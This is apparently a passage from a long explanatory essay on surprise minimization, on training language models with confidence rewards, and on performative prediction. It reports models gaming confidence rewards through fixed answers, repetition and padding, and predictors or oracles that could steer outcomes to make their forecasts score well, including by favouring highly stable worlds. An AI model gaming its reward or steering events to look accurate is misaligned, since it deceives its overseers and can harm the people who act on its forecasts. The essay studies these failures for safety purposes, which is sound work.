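The maze experiment confirms the objection for an agent without inherited expectations. Friston's reply would require giving the agent such expectations, but the newer methods all change what it is rewarded for instead.

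The adaptive agent and the mixture method add the opposite reward to SMiRL's, along with a rule for choosing between the two. The adaptive agent ultimately aims to raise or lower entropy, whichever is easier, which is closer to a drive for control than for calm. PRIME drops SMiRL's reward. Free-energy theorists have argued that an organism explores, and accepts more surprise for a while, so that it will be less surprised later. Furutanpey and Dustdar reverse this order: they start with a drive to learn, and the avoidance of surprise follows from it. The theorists' argument doesn't give SMiRL a reason to explore the maze, because standing still there leaves almost no later surprise to reduce.

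The adversarial method comes closest to keeping the original objective, because Control is still rewarded only for low surprise. Control still heads for the dark room, and the coverage theorem depends on this. The exploration comes from an opponent that keeps forcing it out. In effect, the method makes a calm world unstable, and surprise minimization was already known to produce useful behavior in unstable worlds.

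Furutanpey and Dustdar claim that the dark room problem doesn't arise for PRIME, because the agent has no incentive to keep its states from varying. This is true in a world without noise, where an agent that has finished learning could pace up and down or watch a flashing lamp without penalty. In a world with persistent noise and a quiet corner, the penalty would push the agent toward the corner once it had learned everything else. It would then end up much like Thornton's creature in the dark room, though only after exploring the rest of its world.

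## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models by rewarding the models' confidence in their own answers, without labeling which answers are correct. These experiments use models with billions of parameters and are the closest large-scale analogue of surprise minimization. Accuracy often rises at first but falls if training continues.

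A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. To improve a model's math, developers usually have it write several solutions to each problem and reward those whose final answer matches an answer key. Confidence rewards replace this check with a number computed from the model's own output.

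Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions earn 1 and two earn 0, the results are +1 and −1, and training makes the two that earned 1 more likely and the other two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

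### Four measures of confidence

In the formulas below, p_t is the model's distribution over token t, y_t is the token it drew, T is the length of the solution, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | Near-certainty about each token |
| Log-probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) | Writing tokens that were likely |
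| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Ruling out most of the vocabulary |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common one, otherwise 0 | Agreement between solutions |

The log-probability reward is SMiRL's reward applied to text, because it is higher when the tokens are less surprising. For solutions of a fixed length, its average equals the token entropy reward.

Self-certainty measures something slightly different from entropy. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly, its entropy is 0.63 bits and its self-certainty is 1.72 bits. If it gives two tokens 49% each and the other two 1% each, its entropy is 1.14 bits and its self-certainty is 1.84 bits. The entropy reward is higher for the first distribution because one token is much more likely than the others, but self-certainty is higher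 for the second because its unlikely tokens have probabilities closer to zero.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the first three rewards all make a model's choices less random. Their proofs for log-probability and self-certainty assume a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every choice. Majority voting does not depend on the wording of a solution and narrows only the final answer.

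### How probability moves to the favored answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a model's answers. Training normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If the most common answer has probability p, and training runs until it finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability is

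p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and various other answers 25% of the time. If β = 1 and each round starts from the result of the last, the probabilities change as follows.

| Rounds | Favored wrong answer | Correct answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
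| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The formula has no term for correctness, so if the 40% answer had been the right one, it would have risen to 99% in the same way. Real experiments use a much smaller β, often 0.001 to 0.005. With values that small, the formula raises the favored answer's probability almost to 100% in one round, but each training step covers only part of that distance. He and colleagues proved that this probability approaches 1 as long as the answer stays the most common one and each step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

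This process can raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the model's most common answer is right and has a probability of 40%. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of 20%. The model would then get 32 problems right on average. If training raises the probability of the most common answer to 100% on every problem, the model gets 60 right, even though its most common answers are the same as before.

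He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, using the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. It corrected a wrong answer on two problems and made a right answer wrong on another. But training on one problem could still help with others. When they trained the model on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems outside the training set that it had previously got wrong. Training had strengthened the model's preference for its top answers in general, which helps when those answers are right.

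### Gains without an answer key

Peng, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only with negative entropy. They report that it did as well as or better than the same model trained by standard methods on 60,000 labeled examples. They also lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model's output as it wrote, without training it further. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, that model matched or beat GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time. If the model can improve this much without further training, it must already have had the ability.

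In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The table gives their 3-billion-parameter model's percentage scores on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
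| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did almost as well in mathematics as models rewarded for matching an answer key, and did better in programming, which wasn't part of the training. The researchers think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole solution rather than just the final answer. The models trained on self-certainty often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

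Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the token entropy reward to train six models that could already follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500. A reward only for putting the answer in the required format raised the starting scores to 15.6% and 77.4%, so better formatting accounts for only part of the improvement.

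The model in the AIME result trained on the same 30 questions it was tested on, though without their answers, which makes the result less impressive. GSM8K was the only test with separate training questions. On GSM8K, the entropy reward clearly beat the format reward for one model, Mistral-7B, by 49.2% to 39.3%. For the other five models, the two rewards scored within one percentage point of each other.

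Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 57.7% over five tests with token entropy, 55.9% with majority voting and 55.5% with self-certainty. Entropy's lead over majority voting came entirely from AIME. Rewards assigned by coin flip gave an average of 52.8%, compared with 50.2% before training, so some of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding confidence.

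### What the early gains consist of

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 as they trained it on its own confidence. An answer counted in the usual score only if it was correct and in the required format.

| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

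The score rose by 28 answers in the first 20 steps, but the number of correct answers didn't rise at all. The model had merely stopped losing points for format. By step 40 it was solving fewer problems than at the start. (The paper gives 235 as the final number of correct answers, but its own counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the right and wrong totals.)

Formatting also explains the most dramatic result from Zhao and colleagues, whose 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, the model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Rewarding it for its own confidence probably taught it to respond in a way that used the arithmetic skills it already had, rather than teaching it grade-school arithmetic.

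In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, training on a single unlabeled example for about ten steps substantially improved a model's reasoning. The model had been pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test material, so leaked test questions can't easily explain the improvement. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so the result again suggests that the training drew on abilities the model already had.

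Rewarding a model for being less confident can also improve its performance. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, a blog post by Wang for a university laboratory, describes an experiment in which a term favoring higher entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved a small Qwen mathematics model by 27.4% on MATH500. Gains from rewarding confidence in such models are therefore weak evidence that confidence is a good guide to truth.

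### From gains to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority voting over 32 solutions per problem as the reward. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, majority voting matched training with correct answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the majority-vote reward jumped.

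After the collapse, the model wrote a string of essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem was. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the reward, because solutions that always end in the same answer always agree. The random tokens don't lower the reward, since majority voting compares only the final answers.

Other rewards lead to other shortcuts. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was the raw probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as the solution gets longer, so the model learned to write very short answers. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of 0.35, and a 100-token solution has a probability of about 0.00003.

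The token entropy and log-probability rewards led to repetition instead. Both are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding text that is easy to predict. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning at 1 bit each average 1 bit, but adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each lowers the average to 0.11 bits, which raises the reward. Models trained with self-certainty or majority-voting rewards declined more slowly. He et al. varied four training settings and found that nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

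The decline can begin much sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that majority voting stayed stable only for a model specialized in mathematics. Self-certainty collapsed even for that model, after about 200 steps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which mark a change of direction or a further step in an argument. A model is often uncertain at these points, so rewarding low entropy discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 training steps. Losing some of them helps a rambling model reach an answer before it reaches its length limit, but losing more leaves it committed to its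 first idea.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that collapse under entropy or self-certainty rewards concentrates probability on a few tokens and lowers scores on programming and general knowledge tests as well as mathematics. Collapse under majority voting left programming and general knowledge scores about the same, because the model had mainly learned to put a fixed answer in the answer box.

### What delays or prevents collapse

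Training on few problems helps. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and went wrong with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a problem every time, so all its solutions earn the same reward and learning stops. On a large set, they suggest, the model keeps getting problems on which its answers still differ, and giving a single answer to everything becomes the easiest way to remove the disagreement.

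Training on a small set is safe even if the answers the model favors are wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority votes were incorrect, it still improved on two separate tests. The method is therefore suitable for adapting a model to a small batch of questions, but not for long training on a large collection.

Shafayat and colleagues found three other remedies:

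- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of labeled problems. Holding back 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took majority votes from the original model once and kept those answers fixed. This made training more stable and gave similar accuracy.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

The second remedy seems to conflict with a result from Zhao and colleagues. When they used a frozen copy of the original model to score self-certainty, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. This didn't happen when they scored with the current model. The results probably differ because adding text can't change a fixed answer to a problem, but it can raise the confidence score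 from a frozen model if that model can easily predict the added text.

How long a model can train before collapsing also depends on its initial abilities. In tests by He and colleagues, seven models trained under deliberately aggressive settings collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from ordinary training with correct answers. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the two conditions that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sets for entropy minimization. The model must already give good solutions a useful share of probability, and its confidence must track correctness on the problems in question. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that their method can fail catastrophically when a model is confidently wrong.

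He and colleagues expect more from rewards that rely on an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. They tested an intermediate case in which models wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then judged their own work. This worked much better than the log-probability reward, although the accuracy of the judgments dipped around step 200 before recovering. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because checking an expression is easier than finding one, but the judge was still the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

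### Narrower text, unchanged world

Like SMiRL agents, these models can earn reward by narrowing what they do, whether or not this helps with a task. A model that gives the same answer to every problem has reached something close to the dark room outcome, for the same reason that a SMiRL agent stands still in a maze.

The models also sometimes accept uncertainty now for predictability later, as SMiRL's agent does when it steps indoors. A model continues from the text it has already written, so an early choice can make later tokens easier to predict. This may be why some models learned to write out their reasoning before their code. The same effect also explains the added easy problem and the repetition.

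The comparison fails for the world outside the text. A training problem stays the same whatever the model writes, so the model has nothing like a falling Tetris block or a wandering butterfly to control. The uncertainty comes from the model's own random choice of tokens, so better forecasting can't reduce it. The model corresponds to the coin in the earlier example, and it can become more predictable by becoming more biased.

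Token entropy also differs from SMiRL's reward in that it stays low when text changes in a regular way, which makes it closer to the entropy-rate penalty of Jarne Ornia and colleagues. A model that counts upwards from 1 keeps writing new numbers, but its token entropy is close to zero.

Collapse in these experiments is good evidence that rewarding a model for confidence can make it more confident without making it more accurate, but poor evidence that language models would try to make their surroundings more predictable, because these models had no surroundings to act on. Ordinary next-word training doesn't create the same incentive either, since it scores the model on text that someone else wrote.

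### Agents that use tools

A language model that runs searches or computer commands affects what it observes next. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) reports that the model's entropy tends to drop after good tool calls, and uses this drop as a training signal. One version of the method combines the share of entropy-reducing calls with a reward for the correct final answer, and agents trained with it used fewer tools. Another version, which rewards the drop step by step during the task, improved performance.

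This reward can favor useful behavior, because a search that answers a question leaves the model less uncertain about what to write. Such an agent is closer to the one that looks for the goat to find out where it is than to the one that builds a fence to keep its location predictable. But the reward doesn't distinguish between a search that returns a correct answer and one that returns a confident falsehood. The version that rewards correct answers has some protection against this.

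*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer. Some had learned only to imitate commands, while others had also learned to predict the computer's responses. After reinforcement learning, the second group kept a wider range of plausible commands and more often solved a task at least once in 16 attempts. Learning to predict the environment therefore didn't narrow these agents to a few predictable commands, but they had no particular reason to favor such commands because they weren't rewarded for predictability.

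A closer test of SMiRL's logic would reward a tool-using agent only for how well it predicted the results of its own commands. The agent could earn that reward by learning how the computer works, by shutting down programs that produce unpredictable output, or by repeatedly typing a command that does nothing.

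## When a system trained to predict gains from steering outcomes

A forecast can change the event it describes. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of a central bank that predicts a recession. Companies respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely, even if none would have happened otherwise. A forecast can also make the event less likely, as when a warning that a bank is weak leads the government to rescue it. Levmore notes that it is often hard to tell which effect is more likely.

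Most research on scoring forecasts leaves out both effects. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), it assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated openly in 1956. Researchers call a forecast performative if it does influence the outcome. A predictor may then be able to improve its score by steering, which means choosing forecasts or actions that make outcomes easier to predict. Whether training encourages steering depends on where the outcomes used for scoring come from.

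### One event, three kinds of training

Suppose a system announces a probability p that an event will happen, and people's reactions make the event happen with probability

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

The system's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
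|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, and it has the worst score of all.

Suppose the event happened in 30% of cases before anyone published forecasts. A system trained on records from that time learns to forecast a probability of 0.3. It gains nothing from steering, because its forecasts can't change those records. The same is true of language models in ordinary next-word training. The model predicts each word from the original text before it, not from its own earlier guesses, so it can't make later words easier to predict.

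Once people start reading the forecast of 0.3, the event happens 34% of the time. If the developers retrain the system on the new data, it forecasts 0.34, which raises the true figure to 37.2%. Each round of retraining closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.48. The forecasts become better calibrated, but the expected error rises from 0.226 towards 0.25. This happens because retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how the next forecast will change those data.

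A system trained by reinforcement learning, with the accuracy of its published forecasts as the reward, can instead try several announcements and repeat those that score well. The best are 0 and 1, each with an expected error of 0.10. Neither is accurate, since an event announced as certain fails to happen one time in ten. Selection can have the same effect if developers publish forecasts from many systems, each about its own events, and keep the most accurate systems.

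Calculus shows what separates retraining from reward. The slope of the expected penalty is

2(p − q) + 0.8(1 − 2p)

The first term comes from changing the forecast while the event's probability stays fixed, and the second comes from the forecast's influence on the event. At p = 0.7, q is 0.66. The first term is then +0.08, which favors lowering the forecast, and the second is −0.32, which favors raising it. Retraining responds only to the first term, whereas a reward for realized accuracy includes both.

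A system may not learn to steer outcomes even when the reward favors it. A system that announces 0.5 and occasionally tries 0.6 would reduce its expected error by only 0.006, and it would need about a thousand forecasts to distinguish that gain from luck. If it tried 0.9 instead, about 40 would be enough. Steering is therefore easiest to learn when a system makes many similar forecasts, explores widely and gets quick feedback.

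As in surprise minimization, the gain comes from making the event less random. Expected squared error is the sum of (p − q)², which measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q), which measures how random the event is. Announcing 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09. The logarithmic score gives a similar result, but because announcing certainty would risk infinite surprise, the best announcement is about 0.96 or 0.04, which lowers average surprise from 1 bit to 0.66. Unlike SMiRL, this predictor benefits only from next-step predictability, not from low visitation entropy.

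### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers, ℓ for its loss (the penalty for errors), and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model. A model is performatively optimal if

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

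and performatively stable if

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In the first definition, changing θ changes both the forecasts and the data. In the second, the data are fixed at those the stable model produces, and no other model fits them better. Retraining a stable model therefore returns the same model. In the example above, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

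The stable and optimal forecasts can be much closer when the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on a visible clue and on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%. The optimal forecast is 83%, which makes heads come up about 77% of the time and lowers the expected squared error only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.

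Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data don't change too much in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, suppose an event happens with probability 1 − p when the system predicts probability p. A system that first predicts 0.3 will predict 0.7 after retraining, then 0.3 again, alternating forever, although a prediction of 0.5 would be stable. They also showed that under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. How close depends on how strongly the model influences the data, and in the worked example the influence is strong enough to put them as far apart as they can be.

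*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states that in general neither property implies the other, and that an optimal model needn't be the best fit to the data it produces. When the system announces 1 and the event happens 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 would fit that data better, with an error of 0.09 instead of 0.10. But announcing 0.9 would change the data again and raise the error to 0.154.

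Much of this research treats the optimal model as the goal. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observe that stable models can have far higher loss than necessary, and they develop algorithms that minimize the loss directly, taking into account the model's influence on outcomes. This makes sense if the loss measures something the user cares about. If it measures only forecasting error, such an algorithm will steer outcomes whenever the model's influence is strong enough, because its designers set it to minimize that error, including through the model's influence.

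Retraining isn't neutral either when more than one forecast is stable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

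Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under repeated retraining, any forecast that starts below 60% drifts to 10%, and any that starts above it drifts to 90%. The first forecast could therefore determine what happens to the bank, although the retraining procedure never compares the two outcomes.

A system that minimizes its squared error through its influence would do something worse and announce that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run happen 94.6% of the time, for an expected error of 0.054, whereas the best forecast near the calm end, about 3%, has an expected error of 0.078. The system would do this only because the formula makes a run slightly easier to predict than calm.

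Accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a predictor hasn't influenced events. A newspaper that settled on a 90% forecast would be exactly right about how often runs happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape its data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Detecting the influence would require comparing what happens with and without the forecast.

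### Can a better score remove the incentive?

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, meaning any other report has a worse expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether some proper rule would also keep forecasts honest when the forecasts influence the event. They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning it equals what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out.

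They proved that no strictly proper rule achieves this in every case. Under any such rule, honest forecasts of some probabilities earn better expected scores than others. With squared error, an honest 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, and an honest 90% has 0.09. If the event's probability always matched the forecast, the forecaster would therefore choose the forecast with the best expected score. The proof then shifts the event's probability slightly from the forecast towards a fixed value, which becomes the only self-consistent forecast. The better-scoring forecast is now slightly dishonest, but if the shift is small enough, it still scores better than the self-consistent one. The worked example uses this construction, with the event's probability shifted one fifth of the way from p to 0.5.

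Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that if the link between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the optimal forecast almost never matches the probability that results from it, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. For two outcomes and squared error, though, the gap between the two is at most the forecast's distance from 50% times the sensitivity, which is the most that the event's probability changes per unit of change in the forecast. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the gap can't exceed 5 percentage points.

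A simulation estimated how large the errors might be for forecasts over five outcomes, using randomly generated links between the forecast and the outcomes' probabilities. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as for a forecast 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The random links often gave the forecast a lot of influence, so these figures don't show how far off a real forecaster would be.

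For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy. If the designer knows a limit on the sensitivity, an exponential scoring rule can bring the optimal forecast as close to honesty as desired. But by their formula, keeping the error below a tenth of a percentage point at the worked example's sensitivity of 0.8 would require any rule to penalize a small misstatement at least 60 billion times as heavily at one probability as at another, even within the range from 25% to 75%. A model trained on such a score would learn very little about the probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that depends on the sensitivity.

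In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had found a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation when there are two possible outcomes, but the result depends on specific assumptions about how forecasts affect the event. The later result is less encouraging because it covers every link between forecast and event up to a given strength, and a designer who doesn't know how people will react needs a guarantee that covers all of them.

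Changing who makes the forecast works better than changing the formula. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a prediction market settles close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight in it. To see why, suppose that in the worked example the public sees the average of several forecasts, and each forecaster's penalty is its own squared error. With five equal forecasters, each moves the event's probability by only 0.16 per unit change in its forecast, while the penalty for a given error stays the same. The only equilibrium is then that they all announce 0.5. With three or fewer, all of them announcing 1 is also an equilibrium. The protection can disappear if the forecasters are copies of one AI model that training adjusts together, because their forecasts then shift the average jointly.

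A related conflict arises when a forecaster advises someone on a decision. Suppose a manager must choose between a project with a 60% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, and will pick whichever the adviser rates higher. The adviser's penalty is its squared error on the project that goes ahead. If it is honest, the manager picks the first project and the expected error is 0.24. If it claims that the first project has no chance, the manager picks the second, so the false claim is never scored and the expected error is less than 0.05.

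Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that competition can remove this incentive. Two advisers play a zero-sum game, where one gains only what the other loses. If both forecast the hopeless project equally well, neither gains from having the manager choose it.

Competition can create a different incentive if a forecaster can affect events by means other than its forecasts. Suppose a market gives a fire a 1% chance. A trader who raises the forecast to 90% and then starts the fire beats the market's logarithmic score by 6.5 bits. If everyone had expected the fire, the trader would have gained almost nothing. The trader profits from events that only it can foresee, which may make the world harder for everyone else to predict.

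### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, combines several of these incentives. Its machine learns to forecast almost anything, and the people around it argue about what it will do. An intern points out that many questions have several self-consistent answers, so something must determine which one the machine gives. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs closer to what has been observed, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward. An economist compares the machine to a market in which competing strategies gain influence by forecasting well, which raises the problem of the trader who starts fires. Demski doesn't confidently endorse any of the characters' views.

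The intern's point is the most worrying of these, because it doesn't require a faulty or deceptive machine. The newspaper's AI could answer 10% or 90% and be right either way. Since accuracy doesn't determine which answer it gives, that depends on incidental features of the training, such as the starting point, and nobody has checked whether those features favor good outcomes. Something similar can happen slowly to a person who often asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. Their behavior becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce it. This loop produces self-fulfilling forecasts even though no part of it searches for them.

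In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) offered a prize for a convincing reason to expect a prediction machine to make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that the machine's model of the world might include a forecasting machine without identifying it as the machine itself, much as people have brains without knowing how brains work. The machine would also have to finish a forecast before it could know what the forecast was. In that case, it would have no special tendency to look for forecasts that come true because it makes them.

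In the comments on the post, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training tends to favor simple models, and that a model that reuses its own forecasting machinery to predict the machine on the desk is simpler than one that stores the same information twice. Another commenter argued that if forecasts affect the outcomes used in training, a model that accounts for its own influence will be more accurate, so training will favor it. The commenter agreed with Maxwell that this probably wouldn't happen if training used only data the machine couldn't affect.

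The worked example supports this division. Its system has a single adjustable number, so it has no model of itself, yet it drifts to 0.5 under retraining and can learn to announce 0 or 1 under reward. It doesn't need self-knowledge in either case, because the training process responds to the forecasts' influence on outcomes. Maxwell's argument matters mainly for a system trained on fixed data, because how that system behaves once people start reading its forecasts depends on what it has learned about itself.

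### Trained on the past, used on the future

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a large language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data. They regard such predictors as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from AI. Their case depends on the predictor being myopic, meaning that it makes each output as accurate a prediction as it can, rather than choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. A myopic predictor wouldn't take over the world's computers to improve its future forecasts.

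Training on historical data gives a model no incentive to account for its own influence, because its predictions never affected those data. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such training gives it no incentive to ignore that influence either. Suppose one system forecasts as if nobody will read the answer, a second looks for a self-consistent answer, and a third picks whatever answer will score best once people have read it. On historical data, all three forecast 0.3 and earn the same score. After release, they forecast 0.3, 0.5 and either 0 or 1, respectively, so the training data can't determine which system the developers will get.

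Myopia doesn't rule out the third system, because a single forecast can affect its own outcome. A system that maximizes only that forecast's accuracy could still gain by steering the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a system would favor highly stable worlds, and warn that these may be bad because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to act on forecasts of bad outcomes, this would only favor futures that look good to those people, who may misjudge the distant future. People may also bring about an outcome none of them wants. If a trusted system predicts that a share price will fall, each investor does better to sell, and the selling makes the price fall.

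The danger depends on what the model learns. A model that learned only to reproduce patterns in past text wouldn't search for forecasts that score well through their influence. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it is plausible, and would be dangerous, for a model to maximize accuracy in this way, but they don't claim that models generally do. They also think prediction is an unusually simple goal and therefore the easiest to instill reliably. Their warning goes further than the worked example, which supports only the conclusion that good performance on past data can't rule out steering later.

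Hubinger and colleagues expect training data to include text that earlier predictive models have influenced. If each new model learns from data that its predecessors helped to shape, the series resembles repeated retraining, even though each model trains on a fixed dataset. A model can also influence what it has to predict when its output is fed back in as the basis for further predictions. An early prediction can then make later ones easier, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a more agent-like model might choose it for that reason.

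### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't make itself come true by influencing its readers if nobody reads it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea to design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions, and theirs chooses each answer as if nobody will ever read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a system in which a separate component occasionally triggers an "erasure event" that hides the oracle's answer from its users. The oracle is scored only on how well its answers predict what happens in those cases. Because it can't tell in advance whether an answer will be erased, it does best by giving the answer that would be right if nobody saw it.

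Such an answer can be useful because it turns out wrong. Suppose a factory has a 60% chance of an accident if nobody forecasts one, and announcing a probability p makes people careful enough to reduce the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. A self-consistent forecast is 40%. The counterfactual oracle announces 60%, and the chance of an accident falls to 30%. The 60% forecast is less accurate about what happens after people read it, with an expected squared error of 0.30 instead of 0.24, but it prevents more accidents. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also makes the point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help prevent what they predict.

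The design produces little training data, since 10,000 questions with a 1% erasure rate yield only 100 scored answers. It also needs coordination. If two oracles forecast the same events and each has its own independent 1% chance of erasure, people will still read the second oracle's answer in 99% of the cases where the first one's is erased and scored. Each oracle then learns to predict a world that the other has influenced. A shared random draw that erased both answers at once would solve this, but only if everyone who ran such a system took part.

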